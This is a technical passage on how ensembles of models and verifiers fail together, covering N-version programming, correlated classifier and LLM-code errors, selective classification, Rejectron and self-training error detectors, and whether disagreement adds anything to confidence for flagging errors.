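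Algirdas Avizienis, who had co-invented N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for using a small problem and student programmers, and for lacking systematic testing. They argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

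In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA experiments had also used students, and that their own programs failed less often than any for which UCLA had published failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a test of independence has to count joint failures, which the UCLA study had not reported. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics collected joint-failure data from 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence.

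Voting still helped. In their reply, Knight and Leveson report that three-program teams failed on average about 40 times per million tests, compared with 700 for a single program, a reduction of about 94%. If the programs had failed independently, the teams would have failed about once per million tests. The reduction may be enough when the goal is just fewer errors, but it doesn't meet a promise of one failure in a million.

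### Why separate work produces shared errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already shown in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs written by people who had no contact with each other can fail on the same inputs simply because some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write for a task that fail on input x. For classifiers, it is the share of possible training runs that mislabel x. This can be called the input's difficulty. If an operator picks two models at random, both err on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

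P(both err) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If models failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is therefore the extra risk of a joint error, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. This result is an average over many possible pairs, so two particular models can still, by chance, have no errors in common, as the pony and horse programs did.

Suppose three models each err on 10% of inputs in a two-class task, but 5% of the inputs are hard and fool each model 90% of the time. Each model must then err on about 5.8% of the remaining inputs to keep its overall rate at 10%. A majority vote is wrong on 97.2% of the hard inputs and about 1% of the others:

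0.05 × 0.972 + 0.95 × 0.0097 ≈ 0.058

The vote is wrong on 5.8% of inputs, about twice the 2.8% expected if errors were independent. All three models are wrong together on 3.7% of inputs, rather than the expected 0.1%. This matters most to a system that accepts only unanimous labels. With independent errors, one in 730 accepted labels would be wrong, but with these hard inputs, one in 23 is.

Adding models hardly helps. Five models voting together would have an error rate of 0.9% if their errors were independent, but here the rate is 5.1%, and no number of models can bring it below 5%. Most models are wrong on each hard input, so adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win on those inputs.

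Eckhardt and Lee also tried a much milder case, in which about 99% of inputs never cause a failure and even the hardest inputs make only 10% of programs fail. A system would then need 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion, compared with five if the versions failed independently. They assumed these difficulty levels because nobody had measured any.

They also proved that voting doesn't increase the error rate, on average, if no more than half of the models misclassify any given input. A low average error rate doesn't guarantee this. For example, if 60% of models fail on one input in ten and none fail on the rest, a single model errs on 6% of inputs on average, while a vote of three errs on about 6.5%.

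### Giving each model different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, and the formula for a pair becomes

P(both err) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

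Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and joint errors are then rarer than under independence. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood derives the same possibility from a model of redundant hardware.

In the hard-input example, suppose each of the three models has its own 5% of hard inputs, with no overlap. One might do poorly in fog, another on crowded scenes and the third on unusual angles. Each model still gets 10% of all inputs wrong.

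| Errors of three models, each wrong on 10% | A given pair both wrong | Majority wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Same hard inputs for all three | 4.4% | 5.8% | 3.7% |
| Different hard inputs for each | 0.8% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

The models' accuracy is the same in every row, so a developer who looks only at accuracy can't tell these teams apart.

The theory shows that different methods can produce the result in the last row, but not that they will. Two very different networks may both perform poorly in fog. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, separate three things that people call diversity: differences in how teams work, differences in the programs they write, and differences in when those programs fail. Only the third protects the system, and the first two don't guarantee it. Brilliant, Knight and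 Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults behind joint failures.

Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes in the requirements more likely. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because isolation would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps guard against such mistakes. Airbus did use diverse software. No catastrophic failure had been traced to design faults in such systems, but Littlewood and colleagues considered this only weak evidence that the diversity had helped.

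### What a vote has to work with

Nagao and Machida have names for the two limits they place on a vote's accuracy. Error coverage is the upper limit, the share of cases in which at least one model is right, and certainty is the lower one, the share in which all of them are right. (Error coverage is unrelated to the answer rate, which many papers also call coverage.)

If the three models in the earlier example tend to fail on the same inputs instead of independently, error coverage falls from 99.9% to 96.3% and certainty rises from 72.9% to 79.4%. High certainty can therefore be a bad sign. For two classifiers, error coverage and certainty add up to the sum of the models' accuracies, so if those accuracies stay the same, a pair that is right together more often is also wrong together more often.

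Nagao and Machida measured error coverage and certainty for object detection, in which a model must find and name every object in an image. They counted each object separately, so if two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle and neither finds a dog, error coverage is two thirds and certainty is one third. The images came from a driving simulator. Some ensembles ran a single detector, YOLOv8n, on images from several cameras mounted side by side, while others ran several detectors on the image from the central camera.

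| Team | Error coverage | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| One detector, two cameras | 84.5% | 76.7% |
| One detector, five cameras | 90.3% | 68.7% |
| Two detectors, one camera | 90.4% | 72.5% |
| Five detectors, one camera | 95.6% | 62.8% |

A second detector raised error coverage as much as four extra cameras did. The comparison is somewhat biased against the extra cameras, because the experiment scored every camera on the objects visible from the centre, and the outer cameras could not see some of those objects properly.

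Error coverage also depended on which detectors were combined. Three YOLO models had an error coverage of 86.9%, while just two detectors of different designs, YOLOv8n and FCOS, reached 92.2%. The best trio, RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD, reached 94.7%, even though SSD had the lowest score of the five detectors that Nagao and Machida also tested individually.

However, error coverage is only an upper limit, and the voting rules in the experiment stayed well below it. For example, when two detectors miss a bicycle that the third one finds, a majority vote discards the correct answer. Nagao and Machida also report mean average precision, a standard score between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed objects and false detections. FCOS alone scored 0.570. The trio with the highest error coverage scored 0.557 by majority vote, so adding two diverse detectors to FCOS made the result slightly worse. The best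 score for any trio under any rule was 0.593, barely above the 0.588 of RetinaNet, the best single detector.

### Programs written by language models

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* tests whether programs fail independently when language models write them instead of students. The experimenters had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages, using three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, as Knight and Leveson had with their acceptance tests, and ran the rest on tests that included unusual inputs such as the largest permitted values.

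The programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance. On ordinary tests, about 66% of pairs had significantly more joint failures than expected. Reliability here is the share of cases in which a program or team passed every test for a problem. Majority voting raised average reliability from 88% for one program to 90% for teams of three and 91% for teams of five. These gains were 43% and 44% as large as they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

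The experimenters then compared teams of three that had something in common with teams that mixed it:

| What the team shared or mixed | Fraction of the expected gain if shared | Fraction if mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt style | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the prompt made little difference, even though one of the three prompt styles asked for unconventional solutions. This fits the finding that minor changes in working conditions do not prevent shared faults among student programmers. Using a different model helped much more. The pair with the least correlated failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the expected gain in teams of three and 69% in teams of five.

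Even so, no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 98%, and the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 97%. Voting can thus improve on the average member of a team without improving on the best, as in the object detection experiment.

The stronger models' errors had less in common with the others'. Many of the weaker models made the same simple mistakes, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, which accounted for 254 failing programs on one problem. Four models wrote 209 of these, and the strongest models wrote none. This is some reason to hope that errors become less correlated as models improve, but all twelve models are now well behind the best available. Several programs from any one model, including the strongest, still tended to fail together. Writing programs also differs from classification, where a model chooses from a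 short list of labels, so two wrong answers are more likely to match.

### What diversity scores miss

An operator who can't assume that models fail independently might instead measure the diversity of possible teams and choose one with a good score. XEnsemble and its predecessors did this with kappa, averaged over pairs of models. But scores for pairs don't determine how a team of three or more models will behave.

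Suppose three models each mislabel 10 of 100 images in a two-class task, and each pair shares three errors. In the first team, all three pairs share the same three images, so every member and the majority are wrong on those three. In the second team, each pair shares a different three images, so the majority is wrong on nine images, but at least one member is always right. Every pair disagrees on 14 images in both teams, so the pairwise kappas can be identical even though the second team makes three times as many voting errors. Error coverage is also misleading here, because it is higher for the second team.

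Nagao and Machida recommend choosing a third detector that has low certainty with both existing ones. When they extended the pair FCOS and SSD, this rule selected RT-DETR, which gave the highest error coverage. The rule ranked the other candidates less accurately. RetinaNet was last of the five by average certainty but third by the error coverage of the resulting trio. Ranking by average error coverage with the two existing detectors also put RT-DETR first, with RetinaNet second, so the new rule had no clear advantage in this case.

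A score can also count one weakness as several. On one of the programming problems, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but when the experimenters read the code, they found that most of the failures had the same cause. The programs relied on totals, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how its contents were arranged. A different set of tests could have made many more of these programs fail together.

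That is a particular concern for a verifier exposed to attacks or unfamiliar conditions. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the rate of joint errors depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the models. If bad weather raises the share of hard inputs from 5% to 50% for the three models with shared hard inputs, a single model errs on 47.9% of inputs and the majority on 49.1%, so voting becomes slightly harmful. The models themselves have not changed, and a kappa that the operator calculated on ordinary test data would not reflect the shift.

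Some evidence suggests that the ranking of teams carries over better than their scores. On unusual inputs, the pairs of language models kept broadly the same order, and the stronger models again had less in common with the others. The average measure of joint failure rose from 2.04 to 3.39, but this measure also rises with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many unusual tests as ordinary ones. The increase is therefore weak evidence that failures became more closely aligned.

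Results for kappa under attack are less encouraging, since two of XEnsemble's teams had nearly equal kappas but quite different defence success rates. XEnsemble also calculated kappa only on images where the models disagreed. This excluded every image on which all the models gave the same wrong label, which is the error a verification ensemble most needs to avoid.

Counting joint errors directly is better than relying on kappa, but it takes a lot of data. If three verifiers never err together on 10,000 labelled images, this shows with 99% confidence only that they err together on fewer than about one in 2,200 images of the same kind. Confirming a rate below one in a billion with the same confidence would take about 4.6 billion tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments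 cannot justify assuming independence at such levels, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify taking it for granted.

### Which differences help most

To make models less likely to fail together, developers can vary each model's design, training data, task and input. The evidence is strongest for mixing models of different kinds, which helped with both object detectors and language models. This is consistent with the finding that attacks on image classifiers often transfer less well between families of networks. Retraining the same network from new random weights helps much less. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, it draws another model from the same pool, so the same inputs are hard for it.

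These experiments do not show why a different model helps. Language models from different companies differ in design, training data and training method, so any of these could be responsible. The sceptics' argument implies that data should matter a great deal, because a new design can't supply the missing photographs of deer in fog. To test this, a developer could train one design on separate collections of images and several designs on the same collection, then compare how often the models in each group make the same errors. Splitting a single collection would be a poor substitute for using separate ones, because each model would have fewer examples to learn from and foggy scenes missing from the whole collection would also be missing from every part.

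Varying the input can help even when the programs are identical. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Paul Ammann and John Knight took inputs that had made the students' missile programs fail, altered them slightly and ran the programs again. Depending on the fault, the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%. A small change to the input avoids a fault that affects only a few isolated inputs, but not one that affects a whole region of similar inputs. XEnsemble's filtered and rotated copies have the same limit, because rotating a photograph of a deer in fog does not remove the fog.

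Changing the verifier's task is the least tested of these options. A verifier that scores how well an image fits the predicted label, as in Deep Verifier Networks, may fail on different inputs than a classifier that chooses the label. If so, the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula could be small or even negative. But both models may still learn from the same mislabelled training images, and a high detection rate alone does not show whether the remaining errors are shared. To find out, a developer would have to compare the verifier's error rates on inputs the target model gets wrong and inputs it gets right.

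## When does disagreement reveal an error?

Disagreement between models can mark individual predictions that are probably wrong, and its overall rate can estimate the target model's accuracy on unlabelled inputs. A system can do one of these well and the other badly. In the arguing machines experiment, the disagreement rate of 23.3% was close to ResNet-50's error rate of 25.2%, but the disagreements included only about 57% of ResNet-50's errors. The two rates were close because there were nearly as many false alarms as missed errors.

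### Rules that fit the training data

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, proved a guarantee for individual predictions. They start with a fixed collection of candidate rules and assume that one of them, the true rule, labels every input correctly. The candidates that fit all the training examples form the version space, which always includes the true rule. If every candidate in the version space gives an input the same label, that label must therefore be correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener's system answers only in that case and flags all other inputs.

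Assume that some height separates the ponies from the horses in the earlier example. If the tallest pony in the training data is 140 cm and the shortest horse is 150 cm, only thresholds between those heights fit. All such thresholds label a 135 cm animal "pony" and a 155 cm animal "horse", so those labels are certain. The thresholds give different labels to a 145 cm animal, so the system flags it.

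No other method that guarantees zero errors can answer more inputs. If two fitting candidates disagree, either of them could be the true rule, so either label could be wrong. With m training examples and a finite number |F| of candidates, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

answer rate ≥ 1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

If the candidates are the 101 whole-centimetre thresholds from 100 to 200 cm, 1,000 training examples guarantee an answer rate of at least 92.7% with 95% confidence. With 10,000 examples, the guarantee rises to 99.3%.

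With infinitely many candidates, the answer rate can fall to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe two classes of points that lie on two facing arcs, with a straight line between them as the true rule. The lines that fit the training data all agree inside a polygon whose corners are training points. But the arc bulges past the polygon's edges, so new points fall outside it no matter how many training examples there are. However, they can guarantee a useful answer rate for straight-line classifiers if the inputs form a mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

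The system can check whether all the candidates agree without listing them. For straight-line classifiers, it adds the new input to the training data with one label and tests whether a line can still fit everything, then repeats the test with the other label instead. If a line fits both times, some candidates that fit the training data disagree about the input, and the system flags it.

A verification ensemble of five networks is a much weaker check, because it examines only five of the countless networks that fit the training data, and a sixth might label the input differently. Mislabelled training examples cause another problem, because the true rule then doesn't fit the data. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, extended the approach to noisy data, but their method guarantees only that each answer matches that of the best candidate in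 the collection, which can itself be wrong.

### Searching for a classifier that disagrees

Instead of hoping that a few verifiers happen to disagree with the target model's errors, a developer can search for a classifier that does. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, designed an algorithm called Rejectron for this. It needs labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs. The test inputs can be anything, including inputs that an attacker chose after inspecting the target model. For a task with two classes, it works as follows:

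1. Train the target model on the labelled examples.
2. Search for another classifier that agrees with the target model on every training example but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible.
3. Flag every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining inputs, and stop when no such classifier disagrees with the target model on more than a share ε of the batch.

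The search in step 2 is ordinary training on an artificial dataset. With n training examples and n test inputs, the developer includes each training example n + 1 times with the target model's label, and each remaining test input once with the opposite label. Disagreeing with the target model on a single training example then adds more errors than disagreeing on all the test inputs could remove. Each round flags more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

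When the search stops, the target model remains wrong on at most a fraction ε of the batch. If it were wrong on more, the search would have continued, because it could have picked the true rule, which agrees with the target model on every training example and disagrees with it on all those errors. Rejectron also never flags a training example, which limits how many ordinary test inputs it can flag, since they come from the same source as the training examples.

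With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that receives a wrong label and the share of ordinary inputs that Rejectron flags are each at most

ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of classifier is. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, the limit is 5.9% with 95% confidence, and for n = 1,000,000 it is 2.0%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general. For a very flexible type with d = 1,000,000, the limit is above 100% at n = 100,000, so it guarantees nothing.

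The limit also applies to wrong labels as a share of the whole batch, not of the answers Rejectron gives. If an attacker alters so many inputs that Rejectron flags 90% of the batch, wrong labels on 5.9% of the batch would be more than half of the remaining answers.

Rejectron needs a whole batch of inputs because an attacker who finds one misclassified photograph can submit it thousands of times, and a system that judges each input separately would accept it every time. In a batch, a classifier that disagrees with the target model about that photograph disagrees on thousands of inputs, so the search will find that classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues tried a variant of the algorithm on handwritten letters. In one test, it flagged mostly repeated errors. In another, it flagged mostly capital letters, which were missing from the training data.

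The guarantee assumes that the true rule is a classifier that training could produce, and that it stays the same between training and use. If the best available classifier has an error rate of η, no method can guarantee that errors and flags stay below roughly √η, which is on the order of 10% when η = 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that the flags may be unfairly distributed. For example, a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people might flag mostly dark-skinned people. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more varied training data in such cases.

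### Training verifiers to keep disagreeing

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, developed a related method for neural networks. An ordinary ensemble overlooks some errors because the verifiers make the same mistakes as the target model. Chen and colleagues use the errors that the ensemble does find to train a new ensemble that can find more. Like Rejectron, the method needs the labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled test inputs:

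1. Train an ensemble of verifiers on the training data.
2. List every test input on which the majority of verifiers predict a different label from the target model. These are the suspected errors.
3. Give each suspected error the majority's label as a provisional label.
4. Train a new ensemble on the training data and the suspected errors, with only a small weight on the latter.
5. Return to step 2 and draw up the list again. After a few rounds, the list is the set of detected errors, and the share of inputs not on it is the estimate of the target model's accuracy.

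The provisional labels don't have to be correct to help. Suppose the target model labels a deer "horse" and most verifiers label it "dog". Training on "dog" still discourages the next verifiers from predicting "horse". Correct provisional labels help more, because they also make the next ensemble more accurate on similar inputs. In one test, the target model was trained on plain handwritten digits and tested on digits with coloured backgrounds. The ensemble's accuracy rose from 89.6% in the first round to 94.5% in the third.

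Chen and colleagues prove that the method works if every round's ensemble meets three conditions:

- Where the target model is right, the verifiers are usually right too.
- On suspected errors already on the list, the verifiers usually still disagree with the target model.
- On errors not yet on the list, the verifiers are either right or divided among different labels.

The first condition limits false alarms, the second keeps old discoveries on the list, and the third adds new ones.

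Suppose the system flags an input when fewer than half of the verifiers agree with the target model. Suppose also that the verifiers' average error rate is 2% on inputs the target model labels correctly. The system flags one of these inputs only if more than half of the verifiers are wrong about it. If it flags a share s of them, those inputs alone add at least 0.5s to the average error rate, so 0.5s can't exceed 0.02 and s can't exceed 4%. If the target model is right on 9,000 inputs, the system wrongly flags at most 360 of them.

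Suppose the verifiers disagree on an input, and a share p of them agree with the target model. Two verifiers picked at random both predict the target model's label with probability p², so they agree with each other at least that often. If they disagree more than 75% of the time, they agree less than 25% of the time, so p² is below 0.25, p is below 0.5, and the system must flag the input. For example, the target model might predict "horse" while 30% of verifiers predict "horse", 20% predict each of "deer", "dog" and "cat", and 10% predict "frog". Two random verifiers then disagree 78% of the time, and the system flags the input even if all five labels are wrong.

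That much disagreement requires at least five different labels. With two classes, two randomly chosen verifiers disagree at most half the time, so the argument never applies at this threshold. Raising the threshold makes the argument apply at lower levels of disagreement but permits more false alarms. If the system flags every input on which fewer than 75% of verifiers agree with the target model, it will flag any input with disagreement above 44%, but the limit on wrongly flagged inputs doubles to 8%.

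The full theorem, which follows the list over many rounds, requires a threshold above 0.5 and gives only a weak guarantee at realistic values. In the test with coloured backgrounds, the verifiers erred on at most 3.15% of the inputs that the target model labelled correctly and agreed with it on at most 0.57% of the suspected errors. But on the errors they had missed, two verifiers disagreed as little as 26.5% of the time. With disagreement this low, the theorem requires a threshold of about 0.9 and guarantees the accuracy estimate only to within about eight percentage points. The actual estimate was 27.5%, and the true accuracy was 27.2%. The theorem's conditions help explain why the method works, but the method can perform much better than they guarantee.

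### Results on 59 tasks

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 59 pairs of training and test sets. The test inputs always differed from the training data. For example, they were digits in another style, photographs from other cameras or reviews of other products. The table gives average results for ordinary target networks. The F1 score combines the share of flags that mark real errors with the share of errors that the system flags, and a perfect detector scores 1.

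| Test sets (number of tasks) | Accuracy estimate off by: target's confidence | Ensemble's confidence | Self-training | F1: target's confidence | F1: self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (12) | 40.4 points | 33.7 | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Office objects (6) | 5.4 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Damaged CIFAR-10 images (19) | 35.3 | 23.7 | 2.2 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Wildlife photographs (10) | 38.8 | 17.7 | 3.5 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
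| Product reviews (12) | 29.0 | 22.9 | 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The self-training results come from verifiers that adapt to the test inputs. They are trained to represent training and test inputs so similarly that another network can't tell them apart. Verifiers that differed only in their random starting weights gave worse accuracy estimates in four of the five groups, including digits, where they were off by 16.4 points. The exception was wildlife photographs, where they were off by only 1.5 points. The mix of species at the test sites differed from the training data, so adaptation could match up the wrong animals.

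Adaptation explains some of the most impressive results. On the digits with coloured backgrounds, the target model was right 27% of the time and the adapted ensemble 94%. Because the verifiers were nearly always right, disagreement revealed the target model's errors, with an F1 score of 0.99. A less accurate ensemble can also detect errors. On one set of wildlife photographs, the ensemble had an F1 score of 0.79 as a detector, although it was right on only 39.7% of the photographs and the target model on 46.4%. Repairing every disagreement there would have lowered accuracy.

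On product reviews, the accuracy estimates were excellent, but error detection was barely better than using the target model's confidence, with an F1 score of 0.43. Since there were about as many flags as errors, more than half of the flags were probably false alarms, and a similar share of the errors went undetected. Each review is either positive or negative, so the verifiers could not spread their predictions over several wrong labels.

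Extra rounds of self-training improved the accuracy estimate in four of the six tests that Chen and colleagues examined closely, and worsened it in two. In one test, the estimate fell from 69.8% to 64.3%, closer to the true accuracy of 60.0%. In another, it fell from 74.3% to 70.6%, further from the true accuracy of 73.0%.

The method is better suited to periodic audits than to checking each input as it arrives, because an operator has to collect a batch of inputs and retrain the verifiers for each batch.

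### Estimating accuracy from the disagreement rate

An operator who only wants to know the target model's accuracy may not need to find individual errors. Suppose that a target model and a verifier each mislabel 100 of 1,000 inputs in a two-class task. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements depends on how many errors they share:

| Shared errors | Disagreements | Estimated error rate | True error rate |
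|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20% | 10% |
| 10 (independent errors) | 180 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 10% |

Chen and colleagues derive a formula implying that, with two classes, the disagreement rate equals the target model's error rate when the target model shares exactly half of the verifier's errors. The ideal verifier for detecting errors shares none of its errors with the target model, but the disagreement rate would then be twice the target model's error rate.

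There is no obvious reason why two models should share the right number of errors, but Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that two training runs of the same network often come close. They trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared how often two runs disagreed with how often one run was wrong:

| What differed between the runs | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
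|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal had already observed this for runs with separate training images. Jiang and colleagues' finding for runs on the same images is more useful in practice, because the developer doesn't have to divide the training data. The disagreement rate also tracked small differences in accuracy between networks of different widths and depths.

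Their explanation is calibration. If we train a network many times, we can treat the share of runs that predict a label as the ensemble's confidence in that label. The ensemble is calibrated if labels predicted by 80% of runs are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage.

Suppose that, for each of 1,000 images, 80% of runs predict "horse" and 20% predict "deer". Two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 800 of the images show horses and 200 show deer. A random run mislabels 20% of the horses and 80% of the deer, which is 160 of each, so its error rate is also 32%. If only 600 of the images show horses and 400 show deer, the error rate rises to 44%, but the disagreement rate is still 32%.

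The disagreement rate and the error rate match on average across images, but not on each image. Nakkiran and Bansal found a substantial number of images on which the runs disagreed more often than they erred, and a substantial number on which the reverse was true, so the differences nearly cancelled out. An accurate estimate of the overall error rate therefore doesn't mean that disagreement has identified the misclassified images.

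### Where the estimate fails

Calibration on familiar inputs may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one kind of picture, such as photographs, and tested them on paintings, cartoons or sketches of the same seven classes. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the disagreement rate stayed close to the error rate in most combinations. The two rates were not close when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. An operator without labels could not have told these cases from the others.

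Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that the reasoning is circular in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. The estimate is meant to avoid the need for labels, but checking that the ensemble is calibrated on new inputs requires labels, which could be used to measure accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption for familiar inputs.

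Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They ran the networks on CIFAR-10's own test images and on CINIC-10, which also contains shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Calibration worsened on both datasets as they included images with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. So the assumption is least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when an operator most needs a good estimate.

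Even so, the error rate rose almost in a straight line as disagreement increased. Kirsch and Gal point out that calibration doesn't explain this pattern. An operator can still treat a rising disagreement rate as a warning that accuracy has probably fallen, but needs some labels to measure the drop. Labelling 400 randomly chosen inputs gives a margin of error of at most about five percentage points, with no assumption about calibration.

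They also show that the theory doesn't require several models. The average disagreement rate equals the error rate predicted from the ensemble's confidence, and the same equality holds for a single model with calibrated probabilities.

### Does disagreement add anything to confidence?

If disagreement is closely related to confidence, an operator could average the models' probabilities and flag the inputs with the least certain averages. Bernardino and Aparicio (November 2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, argue that disagreement may add little to this method. They ask which of a classifier's decisions, such as a detector's labels of videos as real or fake, reviewers should check first when they can check only a small share.

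They compare two ways of ordering the queue. One uses the entropy of the average prediction, which is highest when the average probability is 50%. The other uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the models' probabilities differ from one another. The two are related by

entropy of the average = average entropy of the models + disagreement

Entropy therefore already includes disagreement. It also includes each model's own doubt, which disagreement leaves out. Two videos show the difference:

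| Video | Three models' probabilities of "fake" | Average | Entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

The ensemble labels both videos "fake". If its averages are calibrated, that label has a 45% chance of being wrong for video A and a 14% chance for video B. Ranking by entropy correctly puts video A first in the queue, whereas ranking by disagreement puts video B first.

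Disagreement could still help if it shows that an input is unusual. In Bernardino and Aparicio's mathematical model, each classifier's score is the sum of a correct signal, a distortion shared by all the classifiers and some individual noise. The individual noise is larger for a "shifted" group of inputs, so widely scattered scores suggest that an input belongs to that group and is more likely to be misclassified. For a given average score, they prove that the scatter can change the probability of error by at most

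0.23 × (τ₁² − τ₀²) / (M s²)

where M is the number of classifiers, τ₀ and τ₁ are the standard deviations of the individual noise for ordinary and shifted inputs, and s is that of the shared distortion. For τ₀ = 0.3, τ₁ = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the limit is 22 percentage points with three classifiers, 6.6 with ten and 1.3 with fifty.

The limit shrinks because averaging cancels the individual noise. In a large ensemble, most remaining errors come from the shared distortion, which moves every score in the same direction and so creates no disagreement. Adding classifiers makes shifted inputs easier to detect, but detecting them becomes less useful.

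Bernardino and Aparicio then simulated 40 combinations of ensemble size and noise, with reviewers checking 10% of cases. Disagreement caught fewer of the ensemble's errors than entropy in all 40, by 13 to 65 percentage points. When the shifted inputs had six times as much individual noise, the gap grew from 13 points with three classifiers to 57 with fifty. A score combining the average with the scatter, which they recommend on theoretical grounds, caught at most 3.7 points more errors than entropy alone. A combination fitted to simulated data gained little and did worse than entropy in several settings.

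Studies with real data also found little benefit from adding disagreement to other scores. In *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026), a measure of how well the system ranks errors improved by 0.131 points when disagreement was added with one method and by 0.102 with another. Both 95% intervals included zero, so the data are consistent with a small benefit or none. In one task from *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025), which concerns predicted links in databases of facts, adding disagreement raised the error rate among the 85% most trusted answers by 0.31 percentage points.

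*Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) reports on three classifiers that detect faults in machine bearings under operating conditions missing from their training data. The experimenters found no significant correlation between disagreement and error after accounting for three other uncertainty scores. Even in the 1,612 low-entropy cases where all three classifiers agreed, 28.2% of the predictions were wrong.

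Other results favour disagreement over confidence. Wiener and El-Yaniv approximated their method with support vector machines, and it consistently beat distance from the decision boundary, a common measure of confidence. Chen and colleagues' self-trained verifiers also detected errors better than the target model's confidence in all five groups of tasks. But both comparisons used a single model's confidence, which can be high on unfamiliar inputs, whereas Bernardino and Aparicio used the average confidence of an ensemble. Chen and colleagues' verifiers had also adapted to the test inputs, so their advantage doesn't come from disagreement alone.

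Bernardino and Aparicio tested no trained classifiers, and their shifted inputs increase only the individual noise. Fog, for example, might distort every model's score in the same direction, which could make the average strongly favour the wrong label. Their proof also averages the classifiers' raw scores to choose a label, while their simulations convert the scores to probabilities before averaging. These rules can give different labels. With scores of 3, 3 and −7, the average score is negative, which gives one label, but the average probability is 0.64, which gives the other.

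Their comparison also concerns errors in the ensemble's own label, while a verification ensemble often checks a separate target model. If the target model predicts "horse" and every verifier gives "deer" a probability of 0.99, the verifiers' entropy is low and they agree with one another, but the target model is probably wrong. A better score for this purpose is the verifiers' average probability for the target model's label, which here is at most 0.01. This score also shows when the verifiers agree with low confidence. If every verifier gives "horse" a probability of only 0.51, the vote for that label is unanimous, although the verifiers' probabilities imply a 49% chance of error. An operator who can see only the models' labels, as with some commercial products, can't calculate this score and has to rely on disagreement.

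## Does verification survive an attacker who knows about it?

An attacker who knows the verifiers as well as the target model can search for a change that fools them all, instead of relying on a change designed for the target model to fool the verifiers too. The attacker treats the whole system as one large model, so each extra verifier only adds a condition that the altered input has to meet. The best measure of the system's security is therefore the size of the smallest change that makes it accept a wrong label.

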